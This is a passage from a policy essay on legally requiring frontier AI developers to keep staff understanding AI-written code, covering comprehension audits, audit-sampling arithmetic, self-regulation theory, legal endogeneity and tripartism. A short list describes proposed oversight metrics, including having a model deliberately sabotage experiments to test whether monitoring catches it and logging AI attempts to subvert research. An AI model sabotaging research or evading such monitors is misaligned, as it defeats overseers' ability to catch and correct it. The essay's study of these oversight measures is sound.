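During onboarding, auditors with the technical skills of subject experts learn the developer's systems and methods, much as a new researcher would. They need source code, internal documents and a long engagement. The design assumes at least the second of the four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which run from time-limited audits of a system to continuous checks meant to withstand deception. At the second level, auditors stay for months and can interview staff. They could work for an outside body or for the developer's own audit department, and people disagree about which is better.

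The auditors then monitor experiments, code changes, upcoming releases and the allocation of computing power. They also watch for signs that people are paying less attention. Bodkin and colleagues suggest measuring how precisely staff specify tasks for AI agents, how much they question the agents' work, how long they spend inspecting it, how well they document it, and how they review code.

Auditors can do only a limited number of audits, but they have a good deal of freedom in choosing what to audit. They might choose a contribution because it is important or novel, or because the team's output has tripled while its review comments have nearly stopped. They should choose some at random so that they can follow trends over time. If a first look suggests that an audit is unnecessary, they can write a short screening report instead, but they must audit any contribution chosen at random.

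The auditors prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so nobody can cram. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last ninety minutes. Contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or generate answers. They must also disclose anything they learned after finishing the work, because the auditors are testing what the team understood when it approved the contribution.

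Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A five-person team has built a tool that tries many ways of fine-tuning a model, scores the results and automatically passes the best version to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code, and people reviewed every change. The team lead explains the design well. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the lead answers that the tool leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague checks the code and finds that the tool instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A broken run could therefore have beaten working ones. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened, and the team fails.

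In the other invented case, an engineer reran a set of benchmarks after the first run showed a six-point swing on one test, then left the first run out of the report. The engineer can list three possible causes but does not know which is right, and admits to having no justification for discarding the result. The auditors recommend more rigour but pass the team despite its poor work, because the engineer understands what was done and what remains unresolved.

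A legislature might find the second result uncomfortable. Bodkin and colleagues reason that staff would have an incentive to hide errors of scientific judgment if these counted as failures. A target based on their audit would therefore set a minimum for understanding and leave the quality of the research to other rules.

### Grades, pauses and appeals

The auditors give one of three grades. For a pass, at least one contributor must adequately answer each question about design, software behaviour and process, and the team must show that it has properly considered its findings and analysis. A conditional pass covers a failure in a less critical area and comes with a deadline for fixing it. A team fails if it shows a significant lack of understanding of important concepts, even through a single critical gap, or if its answers about an important component are generally weak.

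Under the rubric, a team that cannot explain important code normally fails, but it gets a conditional pass if the gap exists because the person who understood the code recently left. A developer whose engineers often change jobs could therefore get many conditional passes.

After a failed audit, the team stops developing the contribution, and the developer pauses any release that depends on it, including internal release, until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. If the team of thirty failed an audit of its rewritten training code, the developer could not give a model trained with that code even to its own researchers. An executive is responsible for completing the repair by a deadline.

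After repeated failures, the developer suspends the whole unit's authority to release anything, withdraws affected releases and adds safeguards. If the failures are systemic, it also has to revise its safety framework. This escalation resembles the enforcement pyramid, except that the developer's own managers impose the measures and the auditors check that they do. A team gains nothing by delaying the meeting, because its work goes on hold if the meeting is not held in time.

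Contributors see a draft of the report and can request corrections. If they still disagree, they or their managers can appeal to an audit review board, which might be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight team. The pause continues during the appeal. The board can order a new audit, but Bodkin and colleagues want it to rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a second meeting would give the team more time to study.

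Employees who do badly should face no discipline and no mark against them in a performance review. This is nearly the opposite of Braithwaite's approach, in which government inspectors would look at how many violators each company had punished. Bodkin and colleagues would have poor results affect the release schedule instead, partly so that staff have less reason to cheat.

In the final stage, the auditors look for trends across teams and report them to management, the review board and, with redactions, the public. They also revise the grading rubric with delegates from the research staff.

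The time required looks modest for a company of this size. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors about three months, or 1,000 hours combined. The developer's staff would spend about 150 hours, mostly in meetings, plus the time needed to onboard the auditors and set up their access.

### How many audits are enough

Suppose that a share *f* of a developer's contributions would fail an audit, and that auditors choose contributions at random. The chance that one audit finds no failure is 1 − *f*, and the chance that *n* audits all find none is (1 − *f*)^*n*. If the auditors want a probability *d* of finding at least one failure, they need

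*n* = ln(1 − *d*) / ln(1 − *f*)

audits, rounded up. When a quarter of contributions would fail and the auditors want to be 99% sure of finding one, the formula gives just over 16, so they need 17. Bodkin and colleagues calculated the number for several other cases:

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
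| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

They describe 17 audits a quarter as a modest budget, which is fair if understanding has already broken down badly. If only 5% of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 58% chance of finding a failure. A 99% chance would take 90 audits, which is most of a year for a pair of auditors who complete two a week. When failures are rare, auditors therefore have to rely more on warning signs.

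Finding one failure is also different from showing that a developer has met a target. Suppose a law allowed at most 10% of contributions to fail. Twenty-two audits without a failure would be fairly good evidence of compliance, because a developer exactly at the limit would have only about a one in ten chance of passing them all. But a developer with a true failure rate of 5%, well within the limit, would pass them all only about a third of the time. A law that expressed the target as a failure rate would need many more audits, or it would sometimes penalise developers that comply and clear others that do not.

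The formula also assumes that audit results are independent of each other. Its *f* is the share of contributions that would fail the audit. This may differ from the share that nobody understands, because it is uncertain how well auditors can tell whether someone understands a contribution.

A developer that writes its own definitions can change these odds without improving anyone's understanding. Suppose AI leads half of a developer's contributions, and 25% of these would fail an audit, compared with 5% of the rest. (The rates are made up, as nobody has measured the real ones.) Overall, 15% of contributions would fail, and eight random audits would have a 73% chance (1 − 0.85^8) of finding at least one failure.

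Suppose the developer's framework defines a contribution as "work authored by an employee". This definition removes the AI-led half from the pool. Only 5% of the remaining contributions would fail, so the probability that eight audits find a failure drops to 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%. The auditors would need 26 audits to get back to 73%. The developer could still truthfully report that it had carried out all eight audits and, in most quarters, that every team had passed.

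The auditors could also have raised their chance of finding a failure from 73% to 90% if they had been free to use all eight audits on AI-led work. Bodkin and colleagues propose a definition that explicitly includes AI-led work, but this only helps if the developer has to use it.

### Standards without a pass mark

Two other papers from 2026 address human understanding or oversight of AI work, and neither sets a level that a regulator could enforce.

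*Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines a Cognitive Integrity Threshold as the minimum understanding that someone in a given role needs in order to oversee AI meaningfully. Someone below the threshold can still click "approve" but can no longer judge what they are approving. To stay above it, a person must be able to check an output for more than surface plausibility, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop the task or refer it to someone else. Being good at one of these does not make up for being bad at another.

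Under the proposal, people would demonstrate these abilities without AI assistance. For example, a software engineer could diagnose a planted bug or walk through the code's invariants, which are conditions that must always hold, such as test questions never entering the training data. Engineers would not have to memorise syntax or be able to write all the code by hand. A team has probably fallen below the threshold if its only way of fixing AI-written code is to hand it back to the AI.

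Bodkin and colleagues present their comprehension audit as a way to put this principle into practice, but it could give different results from the checks that Lin and colleagues suggest. The audit establishes whether someone understood a piece of work when they approved it, while the checks show whether someone could take over when something goes wrong. An engineer might explain last month's design fluently and still fail to find a planted bug in an hour. A legislature would have to decide which ability to test, or pay to test both.

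The target would also have to include a specific number. Lin and colleagues state that their threshold is "not a regulatory proposal", and they leave institutions to specify what each role requires. A statute might require eight out of ten engineers responsible for training code to find a planted bug within an hour, but nothing in the paper would help a regulator choose between eight and six.

Lin and colleagues' most important claim for regulation is that oversight tends to collapse suddenly. While everything runs normally, AI makes up for what people no longer understand. When something unusual happens, people need all the missing understanding at once. If this is right, a target slightly below the threshold for collapse does very little good. If oversight instead declines gradually, even a low target helps, and letting developers choose their own level is less risky. Lin and colleagues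 support the claim with an argument about how people lose skills, but they have no measurements showing where the threshold lies.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, offer things to count instead. They propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and what effects this has. Much of their interest is in the "oversight gap", meaning the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. To help estimate it, a company could:

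- instruct a model to sabotage experiments in a test environment, and record how often the company's monitoring catches it;
- survey staff on how far AI shaped major decisions, such as whether to start a large training run;
- use software to track how much time researchers spend reviewing AI output;
- compare the defects in AI-generated work that received different amounts of human review;
- log real incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert the research;
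- list the actions that AI systems may take without human approval.

These figures would be useful, but none directly measures understanding. Researchers might spend more time on review because the code had become harder to follow. A fall in recorded defects could mean that the AI was making fewer mistakes or that people were missing more of them. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics detect problems only after those problems have developed, and that outsiders would struggle to verify numbers that companies collect themselves. They do not set thresholds, and leave to future work the question of whether and how to require human oversight.

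A developer writing its own target would probably favor numbers like these because they are easy to collect and improve. It might promise that employees will review 90% of AI-written changes. But the team with the fine-tuning tool had reviewed all of its changes and still did not know how the tool treated a broken run. Bodkin and colleagues use such metrics only to decide where auditors should look, and they warn that steady numbers are not evidence of good comprehension.

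### The choices a law would have to assign

A law requiring targets for human understanding would have to settle six matters or specify who will. The right-hand column shows what a developer might write if the law let developers decide each one.

| Choice | In a comprehension audit | A weaker rule that a developer could write |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a contribution | Any accountable unit of work that changes products or beliefs, including AI-led work | Work that employees wrote themselves |
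| Required depth | Deep on design, software behaviour and process; familiarity with findings and analysis | A general account of what the system does |
| Sample | Auditors choose, partly at random | Managers nominate projects |
| Pass mark | Some responsible person can answer on every key aspect | The team answers most questions satisfactorily |
| Auditor | Trained experts who did not work on the contribution | Colleagues from the same team |
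| Consequence of failure | A pause on dependent releases, with escalation | A recommendation to the team's manager |

One weak rule can make several strict ones ineffective. For example, a demanding pass mark achieves little if managers nominate the projects they expect to pass. Even an excellent auditor has little effect when a failure leads only to a recommendation.

Bodkin and colleagues are not entirely clear about who should make these choices. They write that standards of comprehension should not vary with who conducts the audit. Yet they want the details, "including accountability and thresholds", to go into each developer's own safety framework, along with rules on which failures are more severe and how the developer must respond. These statements are compatible if a common rubric sets the depth of understanding and the pass mark, while each framework covers escalation and deadlines.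 But "thresholds" could mean the pass mark itself, in which case each developer would set its own.

The ambiguity matters because SB 53 lets a developer amend its own framework, so it could lower a pass mark that its teams kept missing. If a dozen frameworks started with the same standard, their versions would probably soon differ. Even a common rubric could become more lenient if the research staff who help revise it pushed for easier grading, although their involvement makes sense while the rubric is untested.

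Bodkin and colleagues hope that, after a successful voluntary pilot, regulators will eventually require the audits and accredited outsiders will conduct them. A regulator or accrediting body could then keep the rubric. Under Braithwaite's model, the developer would instead draft answers to all six questions and an agency would reject the weak ones. A legislature could also fix some answers in a baseline standard and leave the rest to each firm. The definition of a contribution would suit the baseline because it takes only a few sentences and, in the example above, changing it cut the chance of finding a failure by more than half. The number of audits is harder to fix in a statute, because it depends on how much research a developer does and how often its teams are likely to fail.

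## The case that self-set targets backed by law would strengthen oversight

A legislature that wanted to require human understanding of AI-built systems today would not know how to settle most of the choices in the last table. It could instead require each developer to settle them in writing, publish the result and pay a penalty for failing to meet it. Most supporters of this approach do not trust companies to behave well unsupervised. They argue that a developer knows far more about its own research than any official does, and that the law can make it use that knowledge. Most of their reasons go back to Braithwaite's 1982 article.

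### Company inspectors can find out more

Braithwaite began with how rarely government inspectors visit. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), an American industry body, inspected 45% of its members in 1968. In 1969 the Securities and Exchange Commission inspected 5.5% of the dealers who were not NASD members. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different dealers in different years and don't measure how thorough the inspections were.

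He had better evidence on thoroughness from the drug industry. An American company usually sent three inspectors from headquarters to its Australian subsidiary twice a year, without warning, for over a week each time, which came to at least 30 inspector-days a year. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance.

The company's inspectors also tended to be better trained, and they knew its products. One American executive told Braithwaite that officers had instructions to answer only the questions government inspectors asked, while the company's own compliance staff "can ask anyone anything and expect an answer". (A production manager at another company's Guatemalan subsidiary described the internal auditors as "a pain in the ass".)

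Insiders can also test staff covertly. A quality manager suspected that laboratory staff who measured a drug at 80% of its proper strength would assume the test had gone wrong and write down 100%. The manager periodically slipped weak samples into the testing to see who would notice. Government inspectors had no legal power to do that.

A developer could test its staff's understanding in much the same way, by planting a flaw in a change to the training code and seeing whether the engineers who review the change notice. An outsider would need the developer's permission to do this, and enough knowledge of the code to write a believable flaw. The developer also has records of what its researchers asked AI agents to do and how closely the researchers checked the results. Outsiders depend on what the developer lets them see and publish, as METR did when it assessed Anthropic.

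But a company that can find problems may not want to. Braithwaite took his examples from the more reputable drug companies, which had a commercial reason to care because a bad batch brings lawsuits and drives away customers. A developer may face no such consequences when its engineers can no longer follow the code, at least until something breaks. He thought voluntary programmes would stop violations that cost the company money and some that did not, but that companies would commonly ignore the rest. The legal penalty is meant to deal with those remaining violations.

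### Rules that fit the firm and change quickly

As in the accounting example, a single rule for a whole industry tends to become very long or very vague. It can also hold back the best firms. Executives at leading drug companies complained to Braithwaite that federal regulations sometimes forced them to use control techniques they considered second-best.

This problem would be worse in AI research because the work changes so fast. At the start of 2025, when Claude wrote little of Anthropic's code, a law might sensibly have required an engineer to read every line Claude wrote. By May 2026, Claude wrote most of the code. Under that law, a developer with a better way to keep its staff informed would still have had to spend most of its reviewers' time reading code.

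Rules written firm by firm can also take effect sooner. Suppose researchers discover that an industrial chemical causes cancer. Under ordinary regulation, every firm waits while the agency drafts a rule and hears objections from all the industries that use the chemical. Under Braithwaite's scheme, every firm would have to write a stricter rule at once. Some would write weak rules and face long negotiations, but willing firms would already be following theirs. The agency could also let one firm replace an old test with a better one without worrying that other firms would demand to drop the old test too.

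Studies of fifty large companies found that internal rules always covered a wider range of hazards than government regulations did. One hazard that no statute covers is that staff may not understand code built by AI. There is also no accepted measure of that understanding, which strengthens the argument for letting developers set their own targets first. If a dozen developers had to publish targets and results, one might use oral examinations, another might plant bugs for staff to find, and a third might time how long engineers take to repair a failure without AI. After a year or two, regulators could compare these measures and see which gave warning of real problems. A legislature that picked one measure now would be guessing. The comparison would work only if developers had to report their results in enough detail for someone else to check them.

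### How a stricter common standard can lower performance

The argument that Braithwaite borrowed from Viscusi and Zeckhauser is easier to follow with numbers. It starts from a simple rule, which Heyes (1998), in *Making Things Stick*, sets out in a survey of research on environmental enforcement. A firm that cares only about profit complies if

*c* ≤ π × *P*

where *c* is the cost of complying, π is the chance that the regulator detects a violation, and *P* is the penalty.

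Suppose the staff at each of three developers can explain 40% of AI-led contributions. Missing a legal target carries a $10 million penalty and a 20% chance of detection, so the expected penalty is $2 million. For simplicity, each developer can either stay at 40% or pay to reach 60% or 80%, at costs invented for this example.

| Developer | Cost of reaching 60% | Cost of reaching 80% |
|---|---|---|
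| A | $0.3m | $1.0m |
| B | $0.6m | $2.5m |
| C | $0.9m | $4.0m |

If the law sets the target at 60%, all three comply, because each would pay less than $2 million to do so. If it sets the target at 80%, only A complies. B and C would rather risk the penalty, and since the penalty is the same however far they fall short, they save money by staying at 40%. The average drops from 60% to 53%. An agency that required 80% of A and 60% of the other two would get an average of 67%, higher than under either common target.

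This result depends on the flat penalty. Jones (1989), in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, showed that the case for a milder standard depends on the shape of the penalty function. Heyes's explanation is that once a firm has decided to violate a standard, how far it goes depends on how quickly the penalty rises with the size of the violation, not on the penalty's overall level.

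Suppose the expected penalty is instead $50,000 for each percentage point below a common target of 80%. A developer at 40% still expects to pay $2 million. But B can now spend $0.6 million to reach 60% and expect a $1 million penalty. The total of $1.6 million is cheaper than staying at 40% or going to 80%. C also goes to 60%, for a total of $1.9 million, while A goes to 80%. The average is again 67%, without any agency having to tailor anything. SB 53 might work a little like this if courts counted every unexplained change as a separate violation.

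The example also doesn't support self-set targets on their own, because the gain came from an agency that knew A could afford 80% and insisted on it. If A wrote its own target and nobody had to approve it, A could write 60%, or 45%. Even an agency with the power to refuse would need to know A's costs, and A would have good reason to exaggerate them.

### A written target gives people something to enforce

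Braithwaite thought a company that had written a rule itself would find it harder to excuse a violation by calling the rule stupid. He had met the opposite attitude in a senior executive at an international drug company in Australia, who said that if the company did "fudge some result", it was the Health Department's job to find out. Braithwaite also cited research on organisations which found that people are more willing to accept decisions they have helped to make.

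He admitted that this commitment would be weaker if the agency vetoed a company's first draft and made the company accept rules it disliked. This is awkward for his scheme, which relies on the veto to stop companies from writing lax rules. A developer would probably feel most committed to a target for human understanding that was easy to meet.

Self-set targets backed by law could make violations easier to prove in court. Chrysler once received civil penalties for building cars that departed from the specifications it had listed in its own application for an emissions certificate. It argued that the cars still met federal emissions limits, but a federal appeals court ruled against it. By analogy, if a developer's framework promised not to start a training run with code that nobody on its staff could explain, a state could penalise the developer for breaking that promise without having to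 prove that the resulting model was dangerous.

The closest precedent for SB 53 in Braithwaite's article is a federal rule on oil spills. Companies that stored oil had to write their own prevention plans and could be fined $5,000 a day for departing from them, although the Environmental Protection Agency read a plan only after a spill. Braithwaite noted that the rule went beyond his own model in one respect, because it punished companies for breaking rules that no official had approved. But a professional engineer had to certify that each plan followed good engineering practice. SB 53 requires no such certification, and there is not yet an established good practice for human understanding that a plan could be certified against.

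A written target could also help staff. If the framework covering the thirty-person team in California had required a named engineer who could explain every major change, the team could have pointed to the company's own rule when the head of research went ahead with the training run. An engineer who threatened to tell the state would have had a stronger claim to whistleblower protection.

An internal compliance group's threat to report a violation would sometimes be enough to make a company fix it. Allied Chemical earned about $600,000 a year from a product called Kepone, and illegally discharging it into the James River eventually cost the company almost $30 million. Allied's chief executive did not know what Kepone was until the scandal broke. Braithwaite had little doubt that the company would have fixed the problem if a compliance group had told top management and threatened to report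 it. Giving in would have been easy with so little profit at stake. Stopping a frontier training run costs far more, so a research chief might well risk being reported.

### Recent versions of the argument

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics in September 2024 for advice on governing AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) responded with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended an approach called "trust but verify". The government would draw on the industry's expertise and require companies to publish information about their systems, while others independently checked their safety claims. They also recommended whistleblower protection and the reporting of harmful incidents. They wanted policymakers to develop clear standards for what companies publish, but took no position on any particular bill.

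*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, applies the same idea to SB 53. Legislators who act early may lock in bad policy, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. On this account, SB 53 eases the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own risk management practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify their claims. This is probably the best argument for self-set understanding targets, since so little is known about how to measure understanding or how much is enough.

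So far, though, California relies more on trust than on verification. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no law there requires developers to undergo an audit. Ziosi et al. accept that the state needs better means of evaluation and fuller incident reports, and say it will also have to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. Understanding targets are meant for the period before full automation, when people still approve the work but may no longer understand it.

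In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) defend management-based regulation for AI in general, from self-driving cars to chatbots. This approach makes companies plan for their own risks. They argue that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for regulators to set fixed guardrails in advance. Like a leash on a dog, management-based regulation leaves companies room to explore, but it protects other people only while regulators keep supervising the companies. Regulators could also require particular practices, such as staff training or adversarial testing.

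Their point about variety has less force for frontier developers, because a dozen companies training similar models are much easier to regulate than the whole economy's uses of AI. Their point about human attention is stronger here, since an engineer who approves code without understanding it has authority over the system but isn't really supervising it. A target for human understanding is one way to check for this.

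Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight companies may merely "go through the motions" of planning, and they consider audits of some kind necessary. They suggest that a regulator might have to approve a company's plan if its AI has a record of causing problems. They also cite studies in which requiring companies to plan reduced pollution and foodborne illness, though the field evidence as a whole is more mixed.

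In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) ask how specific the law should be. Rules such as "follow this testing protocol" are easy to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking, while principles such as "AI systems should be safe and secure" adapt better but are harder to enforce. They recommend that policymakers start mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. They also think the requirements should probably become more specific over time. The nine safety practices they examine include model evaluations, security and vulnerability reporting, but not staff understanding.

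The advice rests on seven assumptions, and most seem to hold for targets for human understanding. The risks are poorly understood, the safety practices are new, developers are best placed to improve them, and regulators lack expertise and information. Developers can probably also cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires. The other two assumptions are that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Both are reasons for an official to assess each developer's target. A law that told developers to "maintain adequate human understanding" and left them to define it would follow the first of the three recommendations and ignore the second.

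### The weaknesses Braithwaite listed

Braithwaite set out nine objections to his own proposal and answered them with varying confidence. Some of his answers work only if an agency must approve each company's rules, which the American AI laws do not require.

| Objection | His reply | Does the reply need approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies would have to check far more rules | Rules for one firm are simpler to check | The problem arises only with approval |
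| Business would capture the process | Local people can object, and national standards limit what officials may accept | Yes |
| Companies would face delay and paperwork | Good companies write rules anyway, and would now need only one rulebook | The problem arises only with approval |
| Legal tradition might not accept private rules as law | Courts already recognise some private rules | Partly |
| Varying rules would weaken the law's moral force | Agencies would insist on important absolute standards, and more convictions would strengthen the law | Partly |
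| Corporations would gain too much power over employees | An elected government could veto their policies | Yes |
| Companies would write rules that evade the law's purpose | No fully satisfactory answer, but simple rules are probably no easier to evade than complex ones | Partly |
| Managers cannot always make staff comply | The rules would carry the state's authority as well as the company's | No |
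| The compliance group could never be fully independent | Separate reporting lines, and a crime of failing to report violations that managers leave uncorrected | No |

The work of approving frontier AI frameworks looks manageable. Federal mine officials told Braithwaite that they could approve most companies' safety plans in a couple of person-days, while an innovative plan might take thirty. At thirty days each, twelve developers' frameworks would take 360 person-days, or less than two years' work for one official. Frontier frameworks are harder to judge than mine plans and change more often, so approving them would take more work than this, but the cost would still be small compared with that of developing the models.

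Capture is the harder problem. In reply, Braithwaite reported that protests by local miners had forced the mine safety agency to withdraw its approval of some plans for supporting mine roofs. Those miners worked under the roofs, so they benefited directly from stricter plans. A developer's own researchers know its code best, but a stricter understanding target would give them more examinations and delays, so outside experts would have to do much of the objecting. Braithwaite's reply also assumes that there is an approval to withdraw. He thought that some limits, such as the amount of dust in a coal mine, should be national and non-negotiable.

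He was least sure of his answer to the problem of evasion. He wrote that company lawyers would study the rules more carefully than any official, and that many companies would get something past the agency. He suspected that complex government rules were just as easy to evade, but said that only evidence could settle the question. SB 53 does not require an agency to approve a developer's rules at all. Critics also warn of a slower danger, legal endogeneity, in which companies' own practices come to define what the law is taken to require.

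The last two replies hold even without an approval process. SB 53 already gives a developer's rules some legal force, so a manager who wants engineers to study AI-written code can tell them that the law requires it. Independence needs more than that, and SB 53 lacks the criminal duty to report that Braithwaite wanted. But a legislature could copy a precedent from the drug industry without creating an approval process. At some American drug companies, the quality control director signed a written decision on each batch, and only the president could overrule it, also in writing. A law could give the person in charge of a developer's target for human understanding the same power over training runs.

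## The case that self-set targets would entrench developers' control

Braithwaite worried that company lawyers would evade regulation by slipping weak rules past an agency. Some critics of self-regulation have a more serious worry, that companies could end up controlling the standard they have to meet even if they act in good faith throughout. If a law requires something vague and companies are the first to interpret it, officials and judges may come to accept their interpretation as correct.

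The theory behind this worry comes from Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor at Berkeley who studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s. She argued that the practices organisations adopt to comply with a law gradually define what everyone, including judges, thinks the law requires. She called this process legal endogeneity.

### How a company's procedures become the law

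As Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) summarise in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, the civil rights laws banned discrimination at work but did not explicitly require employers to adopt any particular internal procedures. Employers that wanted to show they were complying had to devise their own, so they opened equal-opportunity offices, set up grievance procedures and wrote formal rules for disciplining staff.

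Professionals then spread these structures, with employment lawyers assuring clients that they would protect against lawsuits. Within a few decades the structures were standard, but many did little. Employers often gave their equal-opportunity officers no real authority, and some managers used performance evaluations to cover up discrimination. Others recast the subject as "diversity management", which could include diversity in how people dressed.

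Finally, employers' lawyers cited the procedures in court as evidence of fair treatment. Most federal judges had led organisations or represented large ones, so the argument was familiar to them, and they began to accept it without evidence that the procedures prevented discrimination. Some employees and their lawyers also assumed that a company with a grievance procedure must be complying with the law, or would be too hard to beat in court.

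Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the last step on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether the judge in each opinion mentioned the employer's internal structures, treated them as relevant, and deferred to them. A judge deferred by inferring from a structure that the employer had not discriminated, without examining whether the structure was any good. Deference increased over the period. It was most likely when the plaintiff had little power and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motive.

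In the 2015 article, Krieger and colleagues used the same data and found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge deferred. The effect was larger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees, so pro-business bias among judges does not explain it.

These studies do not establish that deference decided the cases. A judge who had already decided for the employer may have cited the grievance procedure to justify the ruling. Some increase over time was also inevitable, because fewer employers had such structures in 1965. But the finding about motive is worrying for AI, because an engineer's understanding is as hard to observe as an employer's motive. A judge who cannot tell whether a team understood its code may well look at whether the developer had a procedure for ensuring that it did.

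One finding favours self-set targets, however. Research cited by Krieger and colleagues found that diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little to help women and minorities become managers. Agreements with a federal agency that contained goals and timetables for hiring or promotion did help, because employers had to answer for the results. A target for human understanding would resemble those agreements if it contained a number and someone outside the company checked it, although engineers who understand their code are much harder to count than managers.

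### Compliance for show

Legal endogeneity can occur without cynicism, but the law professor Kimberly Krawiec described a more calculating version in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). American law often treats companies more leniently if they have a compliance programme. For example, under federal sentencing guidelines that took effect in 1991, a convicted company can get a lower fine if its programme was effective. But courts and prosecutors struggle to tell an effective programme from a good imitation, so companies can get the same leniency with a cheaper imitation. The lawyers and consultants who design these programmes have little reason to object.

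Suppose, using invented figures, that a programme that keeps staff able to understand AI-written code costs a developer $20 million a year, while one of online courses and signed declarations costs $2 million. If both earn the same leniency, the developer will pay the extra $18 million only if better understanding saves it at least that much, perhaps by preventing failed training runs. Bodkin and colleagues think developers' leaders have a meaningful incentive to keep understanding the work. But that incentive doesn't reflect most of the harm an accident would do to other people.

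In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the legal scholar Ari Waldman applied Edelman's theory to privacy. Laws require companies to protect privacy "by design" but leave the details to them. Privacy officers, lawyers and software vendors turn the duty into policies, impact assessments and records, which companies then offer as proof that they complied.

Facebook's case shows how little such proof can be worth. A 2012 order by the Federal Trade Commission required the company to get an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. The commission still fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, so a favourable assessment need not stop a determined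 regulator. But the commission opened its investigation only after journalists had reported the story.

We can see the early stages of the same process in AI. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on topics such as fairness, transparency and safety at technology companies. This work has become more professional and routine, and companies have adopted more toolkits and guidelines, but staff often lack training and support from their employers. Deng and colleagues want regulation to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance. Most of the studies relied on interviews, so they are better evidence of how procedures spread than of whether they work.

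Developers can also show a judge a certificate. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Auditors who apply the standard check whether a company has management processes, but not whether its staff understand their work.

### How developers would write the first definition

Suppose a legislature required "adequate human understanding" of AI-built systems and let each developer set its own target. Developers would write the first definitions, since they have the code and the staff. One might promise that a named engineer will be able to summarise every major change. Other developers would probably copy this reasonable-sounding target, although an engineer can summarise a change without knowing how the changed system handles a failed run.

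Developers already publish advice that other companies may follow. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, posted a guide called *Steps of AI Adoption*. At its third step, people intervene only when something unusual happens. At the fourth, Claude starts most of the AI agents, and hundreds or thousands of them may run at once. Cherny placed Anthropic at the third step and "pushing toward 4". Bodkin and colleagues found nothing at either step that would verify human understanding. A compliance officer who used the guide as a model of good practice might conclude that a mature company no longer needs people who know its code in detail.

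The public could challenge a weak definition before it spreads, but only by commenting while someone still had the power to change the draft. Present state law does not provide for this. Commenters would also need data. A university researcher could object that asking engineers for a summary is too weak a test, but only the developer would know how often engineers who gave good summaries had missed serious flaws. A law that invited comments would therefore have to make developers publish results from trials of their proposed tests, including the failures.

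The auditors would also learn what counts as normal from the developers, because they train on the developers' documents and use a grading rubric that the developers' research staff help revise. Auditors would struggle to ask good questions without this preparation, but someone who has learned inside a company what a satisfactory explanation sounds like will probably grade by that standard. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that few organisations can do this work, and that most depend on developers' voluntary cooperation, which puts their independence in doubt. They recommend rotating auditors, and describe mandatory outside audits by auditors the developer cannot choose as a strong protection.

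Regulators would face a similar problem. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, which were more likely to cooperate with companies, and less likely to prosecute them, when the agency regulated few companies, the companies were all in one industry, the same inspectors dealt with them regularly, and many inspectors had worked in that industry. An agency for frontier AI would probably meet all four conditions. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that these conditions help trust grow but also make it easier for companies to capture or corrupt the agency. The usual remedy is to rotate inspectors, but then each new inspector has to learn about the company from scratch.

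### Giving outsiders the regulator's powers

Ayres and Braithwaite's own remedy is tripartism, which makes a public-interest group a full third party alongside the regulator and the company. The group gets all the information the regulator has, joins its negotiations with the company, and can sue or prosecute under the same law. An agency that has become too friendly with a company can no longer quietly overlook a violation, because the group can expose the agency or take the company to court itself.

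Their simplest example is workplace safety, where most Australian states had introduced something close to this. Elected union representatives could go round the workplace with the government inspector, question managers at the meeting afterwards and receive a copy of the report. If the inspector failed to act on a dangerous machine, the representatives could pursue the case themselves.

In the AI case, suppose the team of thirty fails an audit of its rewritten training code, and the agency allows the next training run because the developer promises to fix the problem later. Under tripartism, a group of independent computer scientists would have seen the audit report and attended the meeting where the agency agreed to this. The group could then ask a court to enforce the pause.

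The group would need money and expertise as well as legal rights. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that tripartism could work where the weaker party has no power base and no information of its own, and wanted the state to pay for technical consultants. Because companies can capture public-interest groups too, they proposed letting rival groups compete for the seat and letting each group's members vote out a representative who had grown too close to the industry. Such competition requires several capable groups, and there may not be many that understand frontier training code and don't depend on developers for access or funding.

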